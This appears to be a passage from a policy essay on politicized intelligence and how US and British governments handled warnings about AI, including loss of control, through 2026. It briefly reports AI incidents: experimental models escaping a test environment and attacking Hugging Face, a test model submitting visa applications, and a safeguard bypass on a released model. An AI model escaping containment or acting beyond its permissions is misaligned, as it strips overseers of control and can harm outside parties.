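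In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate that put Iraq's chemical weapons at 100 to 500 tons. No earlier estimate had gone above 100, and the higher figure was based on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. The analysts also stated definitively, for the first time, that Iraq possessed biological weapons. To show that it could produce them without foreign help, they relied on one defector and an article in a scientific journal. Three days later the CIA released a public version that omitted phrases such as "we judge" and showed little of the disagreement between agencies. In London, a press officer in the prime minister's office suggested issuing the British dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, because that "makes it more interesting to the media".

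Publication made it harder for the analysts to change their minds, because doing so now meant admitting an error in public. UN inspectors went back to Iraq and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme, but neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered.

The Senate Intelligence Committee nevertheless found no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or pressure" analysts over Iraq's weapons, and the presidential commission reached much the same conclusion.

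Pillar replied in *Paul Pillar*, a Frontline interview for American public television, that the inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that real politicization rarely works that way. Officials came back every morning with the same questions and asked analysts to "turn over that rock again". Papers that suited the policy passed through review more easily than papers that did not. Dozens of analysts, all aware that the decision to invade had been made, each chose a slightly stronger word or dropped a caveat, perhaps without noticing. No policymaker asked Pillar for an assessment of Iraq until about a year into the war. Senators requested the October estimate, which analysts had to finish in three weeks.

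The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* used this account against him, arguing that if the pressure came from the agencies' own reviewers, the agencies had politicized themselves. That fairly describes who edited the drafts, but reviewers who favour what the White House wants to hear are still responding to it.

A more serious difficulty is that, by Pillar's own account, intelligence services around the world believed Iraq had weapons programmes, and American analysts had no strong reason to doubt it. The analysts also knew that American troops might soon face those weapons, which was an honest reason to err on the side of warning. They might have been wrong about the weapons even without pressure, so pressure probably explains the missing caveats better than it explains the mistaken belief.

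Pressure also failed to make the agencies conclude that Iraq and al-Qaeda were allied. Officials wanted evidence of an alliance, and by Pillar's account they pressed the CIA's counterterrorism analysts harder than they pressed him. There had been some contacts in the early 1990s, but nothing close to an alliance. Pillar's colleagues also warned, without being asked, that Iraq would probably be divided and violent after an invasion. One senior official thought this too pessimistic, and the administration ignored the warning. These cases suggest that pressure works best when the evidence is thin and analysts already lean the way officials want.

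### Dismissals and closures since 2025

Betts (2025) writes in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization* that American analysts had worked largely free of policymakers' pressure since the modern agencies began, and that this protection broke down startlingly fast in 2025. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* points out that the administration removed people and reorganised offices without amending any statute.

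The clearest documented case concerns Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In January 2025 Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked for a joint assessment of the gang. The National Intelligence Council reported in February that Venezuela's government was not directing it. On 15 March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members, a step whose legality depended on the government directing the gang. Five days later *The New York Times* revealed the assessment.

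Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, then told the council to "rethink" its conclusion. On 3 April he wrote that "we need to do some rewriting" so that the document "is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard and the president), Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported.

Harding allows for an innocent explanation, since officials had interviewed more detained migrants since February and it is normal to ask analysts to review new evidence. The FBI found such interviews credible and dissented from part of the assessment. But the political purpose is explicit in the April email. The analysts added some context but kept their main judgement, so the pressure failed on this occasion.

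In May, a week after the final memo became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office told AP that the two had opposed Trump but gave no examples. In August, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave a different reason, accusing the council's former leaders of leaking classified information to reporters. Lillis's CNN report, *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*, said it was unclear whether the memo and the dismissals were linked. The timing makes a link likely but doesn't prove one.

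The August changes also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the Global Trends reports, the series that had described a hypothetical new respiratory disease in 2008. ODNI wrote that the group had neglected its purpose and that "deep state" elements had used it for partisan ends. It said a draft of the next report broke the standards of good analysis to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". According to Straight Arrow's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials attributed the closure to the draft's treatment of climate change, which they thought had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

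Nobody outside the government can check the draft for poor analysis. But the agencies' rules require judgements to be independent of policy, so the complaint about the president's priorities is not a complaint about analysis.

Whatever the motive, the closure matters for AI because Global Trends looked much further ahead than the annual threat assessments, which made it a natural place to discuss a danger such as loss of control. ODNI also told its research agency to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

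In the same month, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 people in a post on X. One of them, who had served for 41 years, writes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* (2026) that no explanation ever came, and believes the aim was to frighten serving officers into silence. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), Curlee also argues that the dismissals and revocations are teaching analysts to keep quiet. Both writers are former officials and open critics of the administration. Their accounts show what they believe the motive was, but not which judgements, if any, serving analysts have softened.

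On the public evidence, the administration has not shown that it was removing politics from intelligence rather than adding it. Sihanoukville shows that a charge of politicization can be true. But Gabbard's most prominent example was the finding that Russia had tried to help Trump in 2016, which she said President Obama had ordered officials to concoct. The Star's *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that a CIA review, a bipartisan Senate report and the special counsel Robert Mueller all contradict her claim. The charge against the council's two leaders came without examples.

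Leadership then changed twice in a few months. Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026, saying her husband had cancer, according to AP's *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director* (2026). Bill Pulte served as acting director for about six weeks and announced a 30% reduction in staff. A source in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) explained his first cuts by saying the people affected had no tasks or outdated ones. Critics accused Pulte of politicizing the agencies, according to Defense One's *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director* (2026).

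Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, promised senators "timely, objective, and independent" intelligence (Clayton 2026, *Statement of Jay Clayton*). At the same hearing he repeatedly declined to say directly that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Palmer reports that Clayton has since disbanded the team Gabbard set up to declassify old files. That step and his efforts to win back departed staff may reassure analysts, but it is too early to see any effect on what they write.

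### Four explanations for the brief warnings about AI

Any of these forms of pressure could explain why the American agencies have published so little about loss of control of AI, but so could two reasons unrelated to politics. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Deleted passages, emails or witnesses; a fuller warning before officials stepped in | None of these for AI; the 2023 passage was a single sentence |
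| Self-censorship | Vaguer text after the 2025 dismissals, without any order | Vaguer dangers in 2026, but also two new sentences on human control |
| Lack of evidence | Admitted gaps and low confidence; similar caution in allied agencies | No admitted gaps; no published British odds on loss of control either |
| Honest judgement | A reasoned finding that the danger is small or distant, under presidents of both parties | No published finding; a steady focus on rival states since 2024 |

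Rovner's theory of political pressure fits this case only in part. The administration has publicly committed itself to American leadership in AI, so it has a policy to defend. But in Rovner's cases leaders wanted agencies to publish something useful to them, which here would be an alarming account of China's progress. The 2026 assessment does contain such an account, and it drops the phrase "almost certainly" that appeared the year before. Rovner lists lost caveats as a symptom of politicization, though one missing qualifier is weak evidence.

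The Trump administration has been openly hostile to earlier intelligence work on climate and on foreign influence over elections, which gives some reason to suspect political pressure when assessments leave those subjects out. There is less reason to suspect it when they leave out loss of control, because that omission began under President Biden and no similarly hostile statement about the subject has come to light. Pressure is still possible, since the public knows of the Venezuela emails only because somebody leaked them.

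Self-censorship is harder to judge. The dismissals came in May 2025, after that year's assessment, so only the 2026 edition could reflect them. Fear could explain why the 2026 edition dropped the weapons dangers named in 2024, but it less easily explains why the edition added two sentences on human control. The analysts may have thought those remarks were too general to offend anyone.

The comparison with Britain suggests that probabilities may be missing because analysts in both countries have too little evidence. British analysts did not live through the American dismissals, yet they have published odds only for AI-assisted hacking, where they can study real attacks, and none for loss of control. Lack of evidence would not explain why the American analysts also left out a description, when they gave one for quantum computing.

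There is also some evidence that the agencies' assessment reflects their honest judgement. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, criticise the agencies for understating cyber risks but agree that AI is a "force multiplier" for adversaries. They work at a think tank and had no need to please the intelligence director, so informed people can reach this view without political pressure. But they were writing about what adversaries do with AI, so their agreement is weak evidence about systems that nobody controls.

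More than one explanation may be true. Before the Iraq war, pressure seems to have mattered most where evidence was thin and analysts already leaned towards the official view. Both conditions nearly hold for loss of control of AI, because the evidence is disputed and the agencies were already looking mainly at foreign rivals. Analysts with little evidence would find a strong warning hard to defend, and after the dismissals of 2025 they had less reason to try. If an inquiry asked them whether anyone had ordered them to leave the subject out, they would probably say no, which would fit self-censorship, lack of evidence and honest judgement equally well.

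## What became of AI risk warnings once policy was built around the race with China?

American officials heard about the dangers of AI from many sources outside the intelligence agencies, including a congressional commission, a State Department contractor, think tanks and the heads of companies that build AI models. Most of these warnings reached officials who already thought of AI mainly as a contest with China. These officials wanted competitiveness policy, meaning policy whose first aim is to lead rival countries in AI capability, adoption and sales.

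Under two presidents, policymakers acted on some of the warnings, but they responded more readily to those about spies, hackers and weapons than to those that would have meant slowing down an American company. It is hard to tell how much intelligence influenced these decisions, because officials rarely cite assessments when they explain AI policy. The evidence is mostly the timing of their decisions and the reasons they gave in public.

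### A commission sets the terms

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They asked for $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 and recommended that the United States stay two generations ahead of China in chips.

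They also warned about the technology itself. They devoted a chapter to how the government could know whether an AI system deserved its trust. They also urged the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision. So at least one warning about human control was acted on, with China's cooperation. It was easy to act on because neither government was known to want AI to control its nuclear weapons.

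The government acted faster on the commission's advice about competing with China. In July 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry. In September Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that in some technologies the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible", and three weeks later the Commerce Department cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. The commission was only partly responsible for these measures, since a global chip shortage and worsening relations with China also encouraged them, but both parties now shared its starting point.

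### Leadership and testing together

Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated frontier models as a possible danger in themselves. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and hand over their safety test results. The order covered models that could help people make biological weapons or break into networks, and models "permitting the evasion of human control" through deception. Two and a half years later, the intelligence agencies wrote two sentences on human control of AI, which were much less specific.

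Fiction played a small part in this, as it had with Clinton and *The Cobra Event*. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a film at Camp David, a *Mission: Impossible* about a rogue AI, and found more to worry about. By then Biden had also met scientists and company heads, and Reed described him as already concerned.

A year later, the White House issued a national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its full title lists leadership first, then national security uses, then safety, security and trustworthiness. In it, Biden told the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body inside the Commerce Department, to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, behave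 maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with these capabilities. Biden also told the intelligence agencies to make foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for collection.

The warnings had by now led to modest action. Officials could learn that a model was dangerous but had no new power to stop its release. Testing depended on the companies' consent, which OpenAI and Anthropic had given in August 2024. Congress had provided $10 million for the institute, while Britain had started its own with £100 million. And because Congress had put none of the requirements into law, the next president could remove them without its approval.

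### The Gladstone report

In November 2022 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau gave Gladstone AI, a four-person company, a $250,000 contract to study the risks of advanced AI. The company spoke to more than 200 people in government, industry and research. Its report, made public in March 2024, warned that advanced AI could in the worst case pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", through weapons or loss of control.

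The warning was not intelligence, since it drew on no intercepts or informants and no agency had reviewed its judgements. Its odds came from private conversations in which several AI researchers put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. These figures were presented as informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but this is little evidence against the estimates, because even at 20% the most likely outcome was no incident.

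The report mainly proposed making it illegal to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power without a licence. It also suggested that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' inner workings. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at CSIS, told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt a limit on training. The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views. When journalists asked the White House about the report, a spokesperson praised Biden's executive order and called on Congress to pass legislation.

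The State Department paid for and received the report, and somebody there presumably read it. There is no public evidence that a senior official believed its warning about extinction. It didn't help that the warning came through a bureau that deals with foreign weapons and has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco. Meyer's advice to warners applies here too, because a ban on training larger models was close to politically unthinkable in 2024. The report's proposal for tighter control of AI chips met no such resistance, but Biden's officials were already tightening those controls for their own reasons.

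### What survived in 2025

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation, and Trump did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Three days later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) quotes his warning in the same speech that too much regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

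In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept testing American models, with the companies' agreement, for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose main title is *Winning the Race*, settled what would stay.

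| Subject | Biden's order and memorandum | Trump's Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with hacking and weapons | Yes, with companies' consent | Yes, with companies' consent |
| Safety reports from developers of the largest models | Compulsory | Not required |
| Models that evade human control | A danger to report and test for | Research on control, largely so that the military can rely on AI |
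| Foreign models | A minor subject | CAISI to check them for security flaws and Chinese propaganda |
| Misinformation and bias | Named as risks | Misinformation and diversity to come out of official guidance |

The plan therefore kept much of the system for finding dangerous capabilities but removed companies' obligation to report. Under the plan, intelligence agencies were also to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and to compare how quickly rival armed forces and spy agencies were adopting AI. This is the kind of influence Pillar described, in which policymakers steer analysts through the questions they ask. Nobody told analysts to play down the risk of losing control of AI at home, but the president had now asked them to look abroad.

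Trump's words at the launch were milder than Vance's. He spoke of "peril as well as for progress" and wanted "smart" rules. CNAS, a Washington think tank broadly sympathetic to the plan, considered it a good start with gaps. It thought companies would probably stop disclosing information voluntarily as they came to have more to lose from openness, so it wanted officials to prepare a compulsory scheme in case that happened. Two RAND researchers, Chorev and Predd, had raised a more general worry in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), when the plan was a week old. They pointed out that recent presidents had often foreseen the forces behind a crisis but had not planned for the crisis itself.

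In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, on the ground that in a race with adversaries American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Biden's AI memorandum stayed in force for more than a year after his executive order ended, until Trump rescinded it with a new memorandum in June 2026, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a push for speed and for protection against foreign theft. The memorandum also requires that systems used by soldiers and spies be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That requirement applies to the models the government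 fields, but not to those a company is training for itself.

### The case for going faster

Falling behind China in AI is itself a security risk, so the focus on the race doesn't mean indifference to security. A country with much better AI could find flaws in its rivals' networks faster than they could fix them, and choose targets in a war before the other side understood what was happening. An analysis in The Cipher Brief treats the intelligence agencies' 2026 judgement of China as a test of whether Washington is moving urgently enough, and expresses doubt that it is. Estimates of how far Chinese open models trail the best American ones range from about three to seven months, while armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. A lead of that size is little use on a battlefield if the other side deploys its models sooner. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, drew the same conclusion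 in his January 2026 AI strategy, declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly.

Staying ahead of China may also be the way to get safety. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in Beijing that the two governments would draw up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Bessent said such talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and that China would hardly be holding them if it were far ahead. A country that slowed down alone would have less to offer or threaten in such talks.

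One country's caution may barely reduce the danger, and this is the hardest argument to answer. In an invented example, American companies contribute six percentage points to the chance of a loss-of-control disaster and Chinese companies contribute two, for a total of about 8%. If the American companies slow down and halve their share, but the Chinese companies rush to overtake them and double theirs, the total falls only to 7%. The United States would have given up its lead to reduce the risk by one percentage point. If both sides slowed down and halved their shares, the total would fall to 4%.

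The argument depends on whether Chinese developers would speed up and on how long the lead is. If they would not speed up, perhaps because they lack chips, then slowing down unilaterally brings the total to 5%, a large gain. If the lead is long enough, the leader can use part of it for testing and still be ahead. The Action Plan does not specify how long a lead would be enough. Without such a figure, policymakers can treat a lead of any length as a reason not to slow down.

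In June 2025, Mark Beall told the House committee on competition with China that the United States was in two separate races. Beall had run AI policy at a Pentagon office and was one of the three writers of the Gladstone report. The first race was the familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win with faster construction, less regulation and better protection against theft. The second was towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Beall argued that this race sets humanity against its own creation and "cannot be won – only survived". He recommended a narrow dialogue with China about it, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing.

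Beall's approach was more persuasive than the Gladstone report's. He welcomed the attention that the race with China was getting and set out how to win it before he asked for talks about the other race. The weakness is that the two races are hard to separate in practice. Both use the same chips, researchers and models, and nobody has agreed where the first ends and the second begins, so a company told to win one and stay out of the other would not know when to stop. Still, the invented figures above suggest why he wanted a deal with China rather than an American pause. The protocol that Bessent announced is a step towards talks, but it deals with terrorists who get hold of a model and doesn't cover models that their own makers can't control.

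### Selling chips to the rival

U.S. officials have not heeded every warning about China, as their decisions on chip exports show. Biden's government restricted sales of the best chips to China for fear that its military would use them, as DW recounts, and *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) notes that Trump's first administration had reasoned in the same way. In April 2025 Trump stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip weakened to comply with the export rules. He reversed that decision in the summer, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December he allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, the much stronger chip from which it had derived the H20, in return for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported.

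On the day of that announcement, the Justice Department made public a case against people accused of smuggling the same chips to China. The department called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority", according to The National (2025).

Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said Trump had concluded that the security risk of the sale was low because China's own Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials had considered options ranging from selling nothing to selling enough in China to overwhelm Huawei. If the comparison with Huawei was right, a ban would have cost Nvidia money and protected its main competitor. Intelligence agencies exist partly to check such claims about foreign technology, but the public account of this one comes from a single unnamed person. California Insider's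 *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* reports that lawmakers asked to see the Commerce Department's assessment of China's best chips. No intelligence assessment of the sale has become public, so nobody outside the government can say whether analysts supported it, opposed it or were asked.

Matthew Pottinger, who had told Trump in January 2020 how serious the coronavirus would be, also opposed the sale. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that he told Congress in January 2026 that the administration was on the "wrong track". By then he was a former official and did not have a daily briefing where he could raise his objections.

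For months the decision had little effect. The Cipher Brief reported that by May about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, had permission to buy the chips but had received none, because the Chinese government was steering companies towards domestic chips. In July a Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

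A different warning became public in the autumn of 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed China's main spy agency had targeted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, through an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Two Democratic senators wrote in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024. In another letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senior Democrats cited reports that Trump and Lutnick had been told of the matter, and that Trump had learned of it in the autumn of 2025, before he approved the H200.

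The letters come from political opponents repeating press reports, and the suspicion about the executive is unproven. A warning about an attempt to spy on one man is also different from advice against selling a chip. Even if the reports are accurate, the most anyone has shown is that officials received the warning. An Axios headline cited in the Finance Committee letter says only that Lutnick "was sent" it.

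Congress reacted within days of the story becoming public. The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman agreed to seek joint testimony from Lutnick and Bessent, whom reports had described as divided over chip exports, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). By the end of November, members of both parties wanted tighter limits and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, as Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. Some lawmakers also want intelligence agencies to review chip licences. After closed interviews in early December, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, promised more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

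### From "hoax" to guardrails

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. No one who had backed earlier warnings about loss of control knew more about the technology or had more to lose.

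Trump answered two days later in six social media posts. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the idea that AI would take over to the "Global Warming Scam" and the Russia investigation, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) recounts that he also wondered why company heads would ask for rules that could ruin them, and argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. The warning had reached the president, but it failed at the third step, belief, when he publicly rejected it. Basu thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to take it from him. If so, better evidence about the models would not have done much to persuade him.

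The same weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a warning that AI endangered his country. He called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and singled out the hacking abilities of two American models. Intelligence chiefs in both countries were now telling their leaders that the other country's AI was a threat, and each side could cite the other's statements as evidence.

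Trump's position then changed quickly. On 29 September technology executives came to lunch at the White House, and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord. They promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, according to Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as self-policing.

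The "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton followed within a week. AFP reported one of its aims in the headline *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In an interview quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), Clayton said the president wanted to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests came first. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The members discussed no new laws, but they warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents, after an Anthropic test model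 had submitted visa applications. A Pentagon official on the force is building a system for such reports.

A month after the president called the danger a hoax, his own task force had made it a subject for official study. This moves the warning from belief to priority, or at least appears to. But while the director of national intelligence chairs the group, the president's science advisers will write the report. Nguyen also expects the task force to ask whether any safety standard would weaken the United States against China, which would let concerns about competitiveness block a standard even if the report confirms the danger.

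The president's later remarks fit that expectation. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The incidents, the company heads and the midterm elections, in which data centres had become a major issue, could all explain the softer tone, but there is no public sign that an intelligence assessment contributed to it.

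### Which warnings got through

The table gives the furthest step that the public record supports. A classified briefing could move any of the entries.

| Warning | Furthest step shown | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| The commission, on nuclear decisions, 2021 | Action | Agreed a statement with China in 2024 |
| Scientists and companies, on dangerous capabilities, 2023 | Action, partly reversed | Ended compulsory reports, kept voluntary tests |
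| Gladstone, on loss of control, 2024 | Received, probably read | Pointed to existing policy |
| Beall, on superintelligence, 2025 | Received | Agreed to a protocol with China on a narrower danger |
| Intelligence on the targeting of Nvidia's chief, 2025 | Reportedly received | Allowed the H200; restricted seven firms a year later |
| AI company heads, on loss of control, 2026 | Priority, after public disbelief | Took voluntary pledges and ordered a report |

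Thinking of AI as a race has most of its effect at the fourth step. An official can believe everything in a warning about loss of control and still decide to go faster. To persuade people that AI might escape human control, a warner has to argue that it will be extraordinarily capable. An official who accepts this will also conclude that whoever builds it first may dominate everyone else, so a more frightening warning makes winning the race seem more valuable. The official then worries most about China winning, and tries to prevent that by speeding up.

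A warning about a rival's hackers or spies doesn't need to be reframed to fit a policy built around the race with China, because it is already about an opponent. Officials can respond by guarding laboratories, testing models for weapons knowledge or buying more AI for the armed forces, none of which holds American companies back.

The chip sales don't fit this account very well, because the president set aside warnings that were about China. Perhaps he thought a country wins the race by selling to everyone, including its rival. But a simpler explanation also fits all six cases: officials avoid remedies that cost American companies money. Export bans and licences to train models cost them money, while laboratory security and voluntary tests mostly don't. The main evidence that the race matters apart from cost is that September's warning came from the companies themselves, who asked for rules,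 and the president cited China in refusing.

### Britain, with no lead to protect

The British government heard the same warnings and had less to lose by believing them, because it could not plausibly promise to win the race. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The next week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He set up the world's first AI safety institute but declined to "rush to regulate".

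Britain's Labour government, elected in 2024, had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it then moved closer to Washington. In January 2025 it published a plan for growth through AI, and in February it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Three days later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech.

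The two renamings look alike but had different results. The American centre took on promoting American technology and examining Chinese models. The British institute gained a team on criminal misuse and kept studying whether models might deceive or escape their makers. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control, and three months later the head of MI5 named it as a partner in thinking about the danger of losing that control. British politicians could hear about this danger from both the security service and the government scientists who tested for it, and neither had to make the warning about China.

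Britain still has no law on frontier models. Its government wants investment from the American companies such a law would cover, and rules from a medium-sized market might not change how those companies train their models. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. No American president has given a warning so close to the Gladstone report's. Burnham will chair a cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. But he indicated that these international principles should come before the British bill that a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

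## Why did one warning about an AI model bring action within a day in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About a day earlier, Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that frontier models would transform hacking within months, but there is no public sign that any government changed its policy in response.

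Both warnings were about hackers using frontier models, so the danger itself doesn't explain why the responses differed. The June 2026 response wasn't routine either, because the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

### Alarm over Mythos in the spring

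In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company thought it too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so they could repair their own systems before hackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the government's response, largely because such attacks could threaten the global financial system.

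Intelligence officials were worried too. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, reportedly described Mythos getting into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". TechSpot took that account from The Economist, which got it from Senator Mark Warner, so it is several steps removed from any test.

Policy moved slowly. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". According to Just Security, Trump was due to sign an order on the subject in May but pulled the draft hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. On 2 June he signed a version that invited companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system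 for early government access*, 2026). A group of agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). When Fable came out a week after the signing, the government had recognised the danger but had not yet decided how to measure it.

By then the security agencies had also begun to distrust Anthropic. Officials had approved the company's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off, but the White House says it first threatened export controls at that point. The *Post* also reported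 that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. This account makes Amazon's call look less decisive. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Post*.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable and found a way past its safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned this to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent.

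The table combines Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction with times from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and dates from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy speaks to White House officials and then to Bessent; Amazon shares its report that night |
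| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call senior officials |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable, by an official's account |
| Friday, 1 pm | A caller from the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| Friday, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
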